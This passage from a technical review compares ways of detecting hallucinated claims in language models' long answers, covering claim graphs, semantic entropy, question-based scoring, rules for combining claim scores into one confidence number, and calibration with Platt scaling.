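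There is therefore little reason to build the graph if the detector only flags claims in the original response. But a program can also use the merged list to rewrite the answer.

### Why the two studies might disagree

No experiment has isolated the cause, so the explanations below are conjectures.

Ties are one possible explanation. Simple agreement gives many claims the same score, and AUROC counts a tie between a true claim and a false one as half a success. Closeness breaks many of these ties, as it does for c and d. Averaged entailment probabilities rarely tie, so closeness has less to add to them. Jiang and colleagues compared closeness with yes-or-no counts, while Bouchard and colleagues compared it with averaged probabilities.

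Some of the 2024 figures support this explanation. Simple agreement has more possible values with ten responses than with five, and closeness's lead in AUROC was smaller with ten in all six pairings of model and question set in the main experiment. On GPT-3.5's biographies, for instance, it fell from 0.057 to 0.046. Jiang and colleagues also tried breaking ties by adding the model's stated confidence in each claim. With five responses, this raised simple agreement's AUROC on those biographies from 0.835 to 0.870, more than halfway to closeness's 0.892.

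Ties are probably not the whole explanation, however. Stated confidence adds new information as well as breaking ties. On GPT-4's biographies with ten responses, it did not help, and closeness still led by 0.016. In another test, Jiang and colleagues kept the scored claims fixed and built the graph with claims from more responses. The scores improved, which suggests that the surrounding claims carry information, although extra nodes can also break more ties.

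Bouchard and colleagues left out degree centrality because they considered it equivalent to claim-response entailment. The equivalence is exact only when the entailment verdicts are yes or no, so their comparison does not include the baseline that closeness centrality had beaten. Counting yes-or-no links on the 2026 data would help settle the matter.

The two studies also scored different claims. Jiang and colleagues scored the merged claims from five responses, while Bouchard and colleagues scored only those in the original response. A merged list is likely to contain many details that only one response mentions, so they all tie at one link. Closeness can contribute most to scoring these claims. Bouchard and colleagues' later test better matches the situation of a reader checking one answer, but it may understate the value of a graph for choosing among claims from several answers.

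The models, questions and methods of linking differed too. Jiang and colleagues had the language model under test decide each link, while Bouchard and colleagues used a much smaller entailment model. One wrong link changes the degree of only one claim but can change the distances between many, so less reliable links might do more harm to closeness than to an average. Random labeling errors are a weaker explanation, because they shrink a lead in proportion to the share of mislabeled claims without removing it. If 20% of the claims labeled false were typical true ones, a lead of 0.040 would become 0.032.

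### Adding links between facts

Later methods change either the measure computed on the graph or what the graph contains. *SeSE* (2025) keeps the links between claims and responses but replaces centrality with *structural entropy*, which measures the uncertainty that remains after compressing a graph into a hierarchy. A claim's score is the uncertainty of reaching it in that hierarchy.

A bipartite graph cannot represent relations between claims. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes claims can be separated from their context, and they leave dependent claims to future work. Suppose the original biography says Malin received the Herder Medal for her maps of the Alps, while every sample says she mapped the Alps but received the medal for a textbook. Every response supports the claim that she mapped the Alps and the claim that she received the medal, so both claims get the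 highest score from simple agreement and from closeness, even though the biography wrongly connects the medal to the maps.

*GAUSS*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, represents each response as a separate graph, with facts as nodes and the relations among them as links. It then aligns the graph of one chosen response, the anchor, with the graph of each alternative response. Facts or relations that don't match raise the alignment's mismatch score, and the uncertainty is the expected score over the alternatives. In the example, the medal would be linked to the maps in one graph and to the textbook in the others, so the graphs would not align perfectly even though they share both claims.

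According to its summary, GAUSS was better than existing approaches at identifying answers likely to contain factual errors, across several datasets and models. It scores a whole paragraph, so a reader who wants to know which statement to check still needs claim scores. It also counts differences in how the facts fit together as uncertainty, so two accurate biographies might have a high alignment cost if one connects the facts by date and the other connects the same facts by theme.

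## Can each unit be tested by asking a new question about it?

The scorers described so far depend on what the sampled responses happen to mention. If three of five biographies of Teodora Malin say nothing about honours, only two bear on the claim that she won the Herder Medal. *Unit-question scoring* avoids this problem by asking the model about the medal directly. The procedure has four steps:

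1. Take a unit from the original response, such as "Teodora Malin was born in 1911."
2. Have a language model write a question that the unit would answer: "In what year was Teodora Malin born?"
3. Put the question to the original model several times, without showing it the unit.
4. Measure how well the answers agree. If there are several questions about the unit, average the results.

Bouchard and colleagues define the score for one question as

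$$c_g(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\eta\big(y_0^{(s)}, y_j^{(s)}\big),$$

where $y_0^{(s)}$ is the first answer to the question about unit $s$, and $y_1^{(s)}, \dots, y_m^{(s)}$ are the further answers. These answers are short and similar in length, so embedding similarity, BERTScore and even exact word matching can serve as the consistency function $\eta$.

The formula compares the new answers only with one another, not with the unit. If the biography gives 1911 but the model answers "1914" every time, the claim about 1911 still gets a score close to 1.

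A question can also assume part of the claim it is meant to test. "Which medal did Malin receive in 1954?" assumes that she received one, so a model may name a medal even if it would not mention one in a new biography. The score is rightly low if the names vary, but if the model keeps giving the same famous medal, the question has produced false agreement.

### Semantic entropy

Exact matching treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. A program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

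*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If group $k$ contains a share $p_k$ of the answers, then

$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.

Suppose the model gives Malin's birth year as 1911 four times, 1908 once and 1914 once. The shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so

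$$SE = -\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} - 2\times\tfrac{1}{6}\ln\tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.87.$$

The entropy is measured in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. It ranges from 0 nats when all six answers match to $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ nats when all six differ. Dividing the entropy by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence score, here about 0.52.

Entropy has an advantage over the averaging formula because it doesn't depend on which answer comes first. Under exact matching, the averaging formula gives 0.6 if the first answer is 1911, which matches three of the other five, and 0 if it is 1908, which matches none. The entropy is 0.87 in both cases.

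However, entropy depends on how the answers are grouped. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the answers in two groups and flagged a correct answer as uncertain. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if either entails the other and they don't contradict each other. This rule would group the two BSkyB answers together, but it can make the groups depend on the order of the answers. For example, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", which don't match each other.

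### The 2024 experiment on biographies

Farquhar and colleagues first considered a simpler test for long answers, in which the model regenerates each sentence from the same starting point. They rejected it because the new sentences often changed the subject, for instance from family to profession, so the variation reflected uncertainty about the order of the facts rather than the facts themselves.

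They tested their question-based method on a version of GPT-4 that newer models have long since surpassed. The 21 biographies were of people who had a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage elsewhere. All 150 factoids were checked by hand, and 45 were false.

A language model wrote six questions about each factoid, in two batches of three, because a single batch sometimes missed an obvious aspect. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, in as few words as possible. Its prompt included the biography up to that point but not the factoid. The program grouped the three answers with the original factoid, computed the semantic entropy, and averaged it over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase like "unknown" or "not available", the program assigned the maximum entropy.

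Including the original factoid connects the score to the biography only loosely. Suppose the biography says 1911 and all three new answers say 1914. This gives a group of three and a group of one, with an entropy of 0.56. If two new answers say 1911 and one says 1914, the group sizes and entropy are the same, even though the first result is much stronger evidence against the biography.

The experiment had two baselines. One asked GPT-4 whether the factoid was likely to be true. The other showed GPT-4 the new answers, asked ten times whether the original was true, and took the share of "yes" replies. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both. It also left the most accurate set of claims when the program discarded up to about 20% of them. When the program discarded more, the second baseline was slightly better.

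This was good early evidence for the method, but neither baseline compared the factoids with other sampled biographies, so the experiment doesn't show that asking questions works better than claim-response scoring. Small differences between methods could also be due to chance, because there were only 45 false factoids.

Farquhar and colleagues identified writing the questions as the main source of errors. Their tests on short answers didn't need this step because the datasets supplied the questions. In those tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across five datasets and six open models, compared with at most 0.70 for the baselines.

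### Weak results on single claims

The 2026 comparison by Bouchard and colleagues included the missing test. The table gives the highest AUROC on biographies for scorers that use whole sampled responses and for those that use questions.

| Model | Claims, whole responses | Claims, questions | Sentences, whole responses | Sentences, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
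| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

On single claims, no question-based scorer exceeded 0.654, and the best reached only 0.56 to 0.59 on science and geography. They trailed claim-response entailment by 0.08 to 0.16 in all ten combinations of model and question set.

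On biographies, comparing the answers by non-contradiction probability gave scores of 0.62 to 0.65, slightly better than semantic entropy, which gave 0.59 to 0.63. Asking the model how confident it was in each claim gave 0.59 to 0.69 on biographies. On science and geography, this verbalized confidence beat every question-based claim scorer for all five models.

Question-based scorers worked better on sentences. On biographies, they came within about 0.02 of sentence-response scoring, or slightly exceeded it, for four of the five models. They usually did worse on science and geography, by up to about 0.05. On biographies, they ranked sentences more accurately than they ranked claims, the reverse of the usual order.

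### Questions with several right answers

Bouchard and colleagues use the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" to explain the weak results. The obvious question to ask is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" But Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a well-informed model can give a different correct answer each time, and the claim gets a low score even though it is true. The alternative, "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?", contains the answer, so the model may just say yes.

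Testing a full sentence can avoid the dilemma. If the sentence lists all five professions, the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has one complete answer. But the model may leave out a different profession each time, so its answers may still differ.

Both faults appear in CVS Health's software demonstration *Claim-QA Uncertainty Quantification (Long-Text)*, which scores a biography of Queen Suthida of Thailand written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table lists four of the biography's 13 claims.

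| Claim | What the question asked for | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She joined the Royal Thai Army. | Her initial involvement with the army | Included her commission as a second lieutenant, "Royal Guard" and "Flight attendant" | 0.72 |
| She served in the Royal Security Command. | The claim that she served there | Mostly "Commander", once "Deputy Commander", once "Royal Guard" | 0.72 |
| The king is also known as Rama X. | His most commonly used regnal name | Sometimes "Rama X", sometimes a longer formal name | 0.74 |
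| She became a full General in 2017. | The claim describing her promotion to full General in 2017 | Mostly repeated the promotion, but one answer placed it in 2016 | 0.96 |

The demonstration removed claims that scored below 0.85, so it dropped the first three and kept the fourth. Nearly all the answers about the Royal Security Command support the claim that she served there and disagree only about her rank, which the claim doesn't mention. Checking each answer against the claim, rather than against the first answer, would prevent this kind of false alarm. The question about her promotion contains both the rank and the year, so the claim's high score is weak evidence that it is true.

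### How much do poor questions explain?

The 2026 study prompted the question writer to avoid yes-no questions and leave out specific facts from the unit. These instructions make the question less likely to give away the answer, but they make it harder to ask about exactly one fact.

Claims that readers can't understand on their own can explain only a small loss of AUROC. They made up about 3% of the extracted claims checked by hand. If their scores were unrelated to whether they were true, they would move the AUROC 3% of the way towards 0.5, as mislabeled claims do. That would lower an AUROC of 0.79 by less than 0.01. The real effect is probably smaller, because the question writer also saw the full response and could often work out who a pronoun referred to.

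By the same calculation, poor questions could explain the whole gap only if they were common. If good questions worked as well as claim-response entailment and poor ones were useless, 44% to 55% of the biography claims would need to have poor questions, depending on the model, and 47% to 73% of the science and geography claims. Such shares are possible, since about eight of the 13 questions in the Suthida demonstration either give the answer away or allow several good answers. But that is only one biography. Bouchard and colleagues found many unsuitable claims when they inspected the data, but they didn't report a count.

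The number of questions may also matter. Bouchard and colleagues used one question per claim, so a single poor question could ruin the score, while Farquhar and colleagues averaged over six. The 2026 study used two questions per sentence, so the better results for sentences may come partly from the second question and not only from the larger unit. Testing one, two and six questions on the same claims would separate these effects.

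Another possible cause is that a model may answer a question differently when it is asked alone than when it is part of a longer task. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 models on 3,000 factual questions. Each model answered every question both alone and as one of five parts of a longer query. For virtually every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong on only 73% to 78% of the facts. In most mismatches, the model was right when asked the question alone and wrong in the longer answer.

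Such a mismatch is a problem for a scorer that doesn't use the original claim. If the model reliably gives Malin's correct birth year when asked directly but gets it wrong in the biography, the new answers agree with each other and the false claim scores high. Checking the new answers against the claim would catch these errors. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues studied small models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so mismatches may be less common in larger ones.

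### Questions as a supplement to samples

*IUQ* introduced *interrogative uncertainty quantification* in April 2026. The method keeps the sampled responses and uses questions to adjust the support they give to each claim. The model under test performs every step. It writes five responses, splits them into claims, and writes up to three questions per claim. In a separate session, it answers each question several times. It then estimates what percentage of the answers contradicts the claim or the claims before it. The claim's *faithfulness*, $F(c_i)$, is one minus the average contradiction.

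One false premise can lead to a series of inventions that fit together, so the method lets a contradiction count against later claims as well:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(1-F(c_j)\big)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}.$$

The exponential term makes the effect of claim $c_j$ shrink with distance, at a rate set by $\lambda$. According to the paper's explanation, low faithfulness reduces the support that a claim gets from the samples. The printed formula instead defines uncertainty as support multiplied by $W$, so a claim that no sample supports would have an uncertainty of zero. The explanation is more plausible, but it leaves the exact calculation unclear.

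The paper illustrates the method with Rory Byrne, an engineer and racing-car designer. Llama 3.3 70B described him as an Irish architect and invented a firm, a tower and two awards to fit that description. Three of the five responses supported the claim that he was an architect, so its support score was 0.60. When asked for his profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated these answers as 50%, 100% and 100% contradictory, so the claim's faithfulness was only 0.17.

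Measuring contradiction also helps with questions that have several right answers, because "writer" doesn't contradict "actor". But invented claims can score well for the same reason. The President's Award that the model invented for Byrne had a faithfulness of 0.72 because a person can win more than one award, so the other awards the model named when asked didn't contradict it. Only one of the five sampled responses supported the award, so checking it against them flagged a possible error that the questions had missed.

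The experiments covered six models, with 50 biographies and 50 LongFact topics. The table gives the average AUROC on claims.

| Method | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that entail the claim | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| Token-level entropy of the answers to the questions | 0.705 | 0.600 |
| Interrogative uncertainty quantification | 0.864 | 0.740 |

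The combined method scored highest in 11 of the 12 tests and trailed closeness centrality by 0.001 in the other. The entropy of the answers alone worked much worse than counting support in the samples. This agrees with the 2026 comparison, even though the entropy here came from token probabilities. The questions seem to add information beyond what the samples provide, but can't replace them.

Most of the gain came from the questions about the claim itself. In a test with four of the models, adding these questions to the support count raised the average AUROC on biographies from 0.825 to 0.849. Then carrying contradictions forward to later claims raised it only slightly further, to 0.856.

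Another experiment compared the answers with the claims that came after the one being tested, instead of with that claim and the ones before it. This lowered the AUROC for all six models on biographies and for five of them on LongFact. *IUQ* presents the result as evidence that earlier text leads models to invent things. But the change also meant that the answers were no longer checked against the tested claim itself, which could explain the drop.

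The gain over simple support may come partly from breaking ties, as with closeness centrality's early lead. Comparing the question-based scores with averaged entailment probabilities, which rarely tie, would show more clearly how much the questions add.

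## How should unit scores be combined into one number?

Readers can use claim scores to decide where to look for errors. A program that has to accept, reject or rank whole answers needs a single number, called the response-level confidence. Several methods can produce this number, and they measure different things.

### What the number should mean

Suppose an answer has $n$ units with scores $c_1, \dots, c_n$, and treat each score as the probability that its unit is correct. A user may want to know:

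- **What share of the answer is correct?** The mean of the scores is the expected share of correct units. This holds even if the errors depend on one another, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.
- **Is the whole answer free of errors?** The product of the scores is the probability that nothing is wrong, provided that the errors are independent.
- **How bad is the worst error?** The minimum comes closest, but it measures only how doubtful the weakest unit is. A wrong middle name and a wrong drug dose can have the same score.

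Two other measures lie between the mean and the minimum. The *geometric mean* is the $n$th root of the product:

$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

A *rank-weighted mean* sorts the scores and gives more weight to the low ones. In the version used below, the lowest score has weight $n$, the next lowest $n-1$, and so on down to 1 for the highest.

The table shows each measure for an answer whose five claims score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.10, and for longer versions that add 5 or 20 claims scoring 0.90 each.

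| Measure | 5 claims | 10 claims | 25 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Rank-weighted mean | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Geometric mean | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| Expected number of wrong claims | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

The longest answer still contains the two doubtful claims, but the mean has risen from 0.62 to 0.84 while the expected number of wrong claims has doubled. Both figures are right because a longer answer can contain more errors even when a smaller share of its claims is wrong. The product falls with every added claim, even one that is fairly likely to be correct.

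The geometric mean is sensitive to scores near zero. HallDetect, the document-based checker by Oukelmoun and colleagues, uses it and adds a rule that sets the confidence for the whole answer to zero if the evidence against any claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it. Suppose 24 claims score 0.90 and one scores 0.01. The geometric mean is 0.75. If the last score were 0, the geometric mean would also be 0, while the arithmetic mean would stay at about 0.86. This rule suits a checker with a trusted document, where a contradiction is strong evidence of an error. It is riskier with sampled responses, because one mistake by the entailment model could reduce the confidence for an accurate answer to zero.

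### Why the product needs independent errors

Ten claims at 0.90 have a product of 0.35. If the model has either identified the right person or confused two people with the same name, all ten claims may be true or false together, and the chance that nothing is wrong is 0.90. At the other extreme, if no two of the errors can ever occur together, the ten 10% risks add up to 100% and an error is certain. In general,

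$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_{i}(1-c_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{no errors}) \;\le\; \min_i c_i.$$

The minimum is therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the answer has no errors. Errors in long answers tend to cluster, so the true chance is usually higher than the product.

The product also magnifies small errors in calibration. If 25 claims each score 0.90 but have a 95% chance of being correct, the product is 0.07 when it should be 0.28, while the mean is off by only 0.05.

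Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model to state its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution. Only the final answer had a label, so the training program had to combine the step confidences before it could reward or penalize them. The researchers trained one version of the model using the product of the confidences and another using the minimum.

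On 100 very hard competition problems, the product version was slightly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones (AUROC 0.88 against 0.86), but the minimum version was better at telling right steps from wrong ones (0.79 against 0.74). Wu and colleagues explain the difference with a wrong ten-step solution in which every step has a confidence of 0.80. The product is already suitably low, at 0.11, so training does little to correct the overconfident steps. With the minimum, the model can reach 0.11 only by giving at least one step a confidence that low. The finding may not carry over to biographies, because these were stated confidences in mathematics, where one bad step can ruin the result.

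### The mean won, on a test that suits it

Bouchard and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum, the geometric mean and a rank-weighted mean on their 2026 data by how well each response-level confidence correlated with the answer's factual accuracy. The mean did best overall, though the geometric and rank-weighted means beat it in roughly a fifth of the combinations of model and scorer. The minimum did worse, lowering the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

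However, the accuracy figure was also a mean: the share of the answer's units that the grader accepted. If the scores were perfect probabilities, their mean would be the best forecast of that share. Manakul and colleagues used the same kind of test in 2023. They averaged the human labels as well as the sentence scores, to reduce the noise in subjective judgments. Averaging the labels is sensible, but it also makes the mean of the scores likely to do best.

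The best way to combine scores could depend on what the combined score is meant to detect. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) scores individual facts, then combines those scores into a sentence score by either averaging them or taking the score of the most suspicious fact. Using the most suspicious fact matches how graders label sentences, since one invented fact makes a sentence false. But nearly every long answer contains some error, so a useful test for whole answers would need labels for how serious each error is. Bouchard and colleagues had no such labels, so their result doesn't show which measure best detects an answer with a serious error. They suggest using the minimum score for high-risk uses.

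The minimum has a weakness too, whatever the target, because it depends on one score and true details that the samples happen to omit can score very low. Suppose each true claim has a 10% chance of scoring below 0.1 for this reason. A biography with 22 true claims and no errors then has about a 90% chance of a minimum below 0.1. A detector that uses the minimum would reject most long answers, including those with no errors.

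### How well does the average work?

The next table gives correlations with factual accuracy from the same study. The claim columns use averaged claim-response entailment. The other columns use scorers that compare complete answers. They show the better scorer for each question set, which is BERTScore for biographies and non-contradiction for science and geography.

| Model | Biographies, claims | Biographies, whole answers | Science and geography, claims | Science and geography, whole answers |
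|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The averaged claim scores are useful for biographies, though even a correlation of 0.70 leaves about half of the variation in accuracy unexplained. They range from moderately useful to almost worthless for science and geography.

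Rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the answers, are lower still, at 0.44 to 0.66 on biographies and 0.06 to 0.42 on science and geography. A few mostly wrong biographies with very low scores could raise the ordinary correlation even if the scores order the rest poorly. Anyone using the scores to sort answers from most to least reliable can therefore expect worse results than the table suggests.

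Whole-answer scorers are more competitive at rating an answer overall than at finding its errors. On biographies, BERTScore on complete answers beat all 13 methods that scored sentences and averaged the results, for every model. On science and geography, non-contradiction scores between complete answers beat averaged claim-entailment scores for every model.

The choice of consistency function matters as much as the splitting. BERTScore fell to between −0.22 and 0.21 on science and geography, while whole-answer non-contradiction reached only 0.18 to 0.45 on biographies. When Bouchard and colleagues also scored single claims by non-contradiction, the averaged claim scores beat the whole-answer version on science and geography for four of the five models. No scorer was best on both question sets, so a user needs some labeled answers from the intended field to choose one.

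The study also included a grey-box baseline, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. On biographies its correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for each Gemini model.

Luo and colleagues also report whole-answer baselines. For three of them, the correlations are 80%, 60% and 40% of LUQ's, to three decimal places, in all six combinations of model and question set. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce such constant ratios. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whole-answer scorers, and the pattern is a reason to be cautious about the paper's other comparisons.

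### Good with claims, poor with answers

On science and geography, claim-response entailment was among the best scorers for ranking claims but poor at ranking answers. This can happen because AUROC for claims depends only on the order of their scores, while averaging those scores also takes their size into account.

Suppose a detector scores two answers about mountains, each with ten claims:

| | True claims | False claims | Share correct | Mean score |
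|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8, each scoring 0.6 | 2, each scoring 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answer B | 5, each scoring 0.9 | 5, each scoring 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Every true claim scores higher than every false one, so the AUROC is 1 both within each answer and across the two. The less accurate answer still has the higher mean score.

Something like this could happen if the samples about mountain A each mention different facts, which lowers the support for every claim, while the samples about mountain B repeat the same few facts, right or wrong. Noise in the claim scores, which Bouchard and colleagues suspect, is a less likely cause, because averaging would reduce noise that is independent from claim to claim.

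Conversely, a scorer can tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones without locating the errors within them, so Amit and colleagues report within-answer AUROC separately. Question-based scoring came close to this on science and geography. With non-contradiction as the consistency function, it ranked claims little better than chance, but its averaged scores correlated with answer accuracy at 0.37 to 0.61, the highest of any claim-level method for four of the five models.

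A good AUROC on claims therefore doesn't guarantee good response-level confidence. A developer who needs to flag claims and rank answers should test scorers on both tasks, and may end up using a different one for each.

### Repetition, importance and length

An average counts a fact once for every claim that states it. If four claims score 0.90 and a doubtful one scores 0.10, the mean is 0.74. If the extractor instead states the doubtful fact in three overlapping claims, the mean falls to 0.56, although the answer hasn't changed. The geometric mean also falls, from 0.58 to 0.35, but the minimum stays at 0.10.

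The usual evaluation can't reveal this problem because the grader labels the same claims that the detector scored. An error stated three times therefore counts three times in both the measured accuracy and the confidence. Merging duplicates before averaging would help, as would giving each group of overlapping claims the total weight of one claim.

Facts also differ in importance. A weighted mean can allow for this:

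$$A_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the importance of claim $i$. Suppose a medical answer has four background claims at 0.95 and a dosage at 0.30. The plain mean is 0.82. If the dosage has ten times the weight of each background claim, the weighted mean is 0.49.

Expected harm may be more useful for deciding whether a person should check the answer. If an error in claim $i$ would do harm $h_i$, and harms add up, the expected total is $\sum_i h_i(1-c_i)$. This total grows as an answer gains risky claims, as it should. The formula doesn't require independent errors, but it does require well-calibrated scores and someone to set the harm values. Bouchard and colleagues gave every claim equal importance, so their comparison doesn't help with choosing those values.

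A poor measure can look good because it tracks answer length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Space*, a study of uncertainty in reasoning models, that incorrect answers are often longer and that many uncertainty scores rely on this. Any score that adds up uncertainty over an answer grows with the answer's length. The product of claim scores falls with each extra claim, and the minimum also tends to fall because a longer answer has more chances to contain a very low score.

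Dividing by length removes the mechanical effect, but Braun and colleagues cite evidence that several scores corrected this way still depend on length. They therefore report their results both with and without controlling for length. One control compares answers only with others of similar word count. If longer answers are less accurate, length is legitimate evidence of inaccuracy, but a program can measure it by counting words, without drawing any samples.

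### Grouping claims by theme

Luo and colleagues designed AGSC partly to stop minor or off-topic passages from having too much influence on the average. AGSC turns each unit into an embedding and fits a *Gaussian mixture model*, which groups nearby embeddings into themes. A unit can be divided among several themes, for example 70% "career" and 30% "education". AGSC averages the scores within each theme, then combines these theme averages, giving larger themes more weight.

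As printed, these formulas have no effect. Let $\gamma_{ik}$ be the share of unit $i$ that belongs to theme $k$, and let $M_k=\sum_i \gamma_{ik}$ be the size of the theme. The sizes add up to $n$, so the final score is

$$\sum_k \frac{M_k}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{M_k}\sum_i \gamma_{ik}c_i
= \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i \sum_k \gamma_{ik}
= \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i,$$

which is the plain mean. For example, if eight claims about a career average 0.80 and two about a family average 0.20, both methods give 0.68. To reduce the influence of the small theme, the weights would have to grow faster than its size. Squaring the sizes would give 0.76.

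Luo and colleagues nevertheless report a benefit from the grouping. On GPT-4.1-mini's answers, removing it lowered the absolute correlation with accuracy from 0.71 to 0.68 on biographies and from 0.37 to 0.20 on LongFact. Replacing the partial memberships with all-or-nothing ones gave correlations of 0.53 and 0.23. Under the paper's formulas, all three versions should give the same number for the same unit scores, so the program must have differed from the description.

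In one of the paper's worked examples, grouping changes what a sentence is compared with, so a sentence about a film's cast is compared mainly with sentences about the cast in another response. If the program did this, the gain came from better unit scores, much as in matched-unit scoring, rather than from a better way of combining them. But the paper states in another example that each sentence is always compared with whole responses. Without a clearer account of the method, the results are not good evidence for weighting by theme.

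The aim is also open to question, because the model may be most likely to invent something in a short passage on a side topic, and a reader would want the score to reflect that.

### Letting a detector learn the combination

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, studied the same problem in detectors that use a model's internal activations. Averaging over a long answer can hide an error that shows up at only a few tokens. Their detector computes 256 learned features for each token, keeps each feature's highest value across the answer (*max pooling*), and passes these 256 values to a simple classifier. This differs from taking the most suspicious unit score because the highest values can come from different tokens and the classifier combines them.

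Max pooling beat averaging the same kind of features in all 12 combinations of three models and four sets of short questions, by about 0.02 in AUROC on average. It also beat averaging in all six tests on LongFact, by 0.01 to 0.12. The labels came from GPT-5 mini, which judged each LongFact answer as a whole from its own knowledge. For the tests with the longest answers, the training data from two of the three models included only 69 and 35 hallucinated answers, so the size of the gain there is uncertain.

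Two other results suggest that taking a maximum is not enough by itself. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of the raw activations, before any features had been learned, it did worse than averaging in nine of the 12 short-question tests. They also tested HaMI, an earlier detector that scores each token and averages the highest 10% of the scores. This is closer to judging an answer by its weakest claims, but it beat average pooling in only two of the six LongFact tests. HaMI's training differed in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

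A sampling detector has no activations to learn from, but its rule for combining scores could also be learned. With enough labeled answers, a small classifier could take the mean score, the minimum score, the number of low scores and the answer's length as inputs, and learn how to weight them for the kind of error the user cares about.

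## Where should the threshold lie, and what follows a flag?

The right threshold for flagging a unit depends on what the score values mean, which AUROC doesn't measure. After a flag, a program can delete the claim and rewrite the answer, or leave the answer unchanged and show the reader which parts look doubtful.

### Scores that rank well but fail as probabilities

Bouchard and colleagues measured every scorer's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives the ranges over their ten combinations of model and question set.

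| Claim scorer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.10–0.17 | 0.67–0.79 |
| Closeness centrality | 0.09–0.21 | 0.66–0.80 |
| PageRank | 0.63–0.78 | 0.66–0.77 |
| Laplacian centrality | 0.59–0.75 | 0.66–0.75 |
| Betweenness centrality | 0.63–0.78 | 0.65–0.72 |

The last three rank claims only somewhat worse than entailment does, but their scores are useless as probabilities. PageRank values are all close to zero in a large graph, so PageRank's ECE is within 0.02 of the share of correct claims in nine of the ten combinations. Multiplying all the values by the same number would change the ECE but not the ranking.

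A well-calibrated scorer can also rank poorly. Of the sentence scorers, the one that counts exact matches among answers to questions about each sentence had the lowest ECE in eight of the ten combinations, but its AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.64. In the extreme case, if 72% of claims are correct, a program that gives every claim a score of 0.72 has an ECE of 0 but can't distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones.

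Labeled examples can repair calibration. *Platt scaling* fits a curve that turns a score $c$ into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bc)}}.$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ come from the labeled data. As long as $b$ is positive, a higher score still gives a higher probability, so the ranking does not change. Repairing a poor ranking is harder because it requires better evidence about the claims.

Liu and Wu (2025), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested this on biographies of 8,541 people written by two small open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. One of their scores for a claim was the share of newly sampled biographies that contain it. For Llama, Platt scaling reduced the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.32 to 0.0002. Taking square roots, the typical gap fell from 0.57 to 0.015.

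Calibration was much worse for some groups of people. Liu and Wu formed 77 overlapping groups from attributes recorded in Wikidata, such as sex, and from pairs of attributes. In the worst group, the squared gap after Platt scaling was still 0.058, about 263 times the overall figure. Its square root is 0.24, so a stated confidence of 80% in that group could mean that only 56% of claims were correct. Overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another had canceled out in the overall figure.

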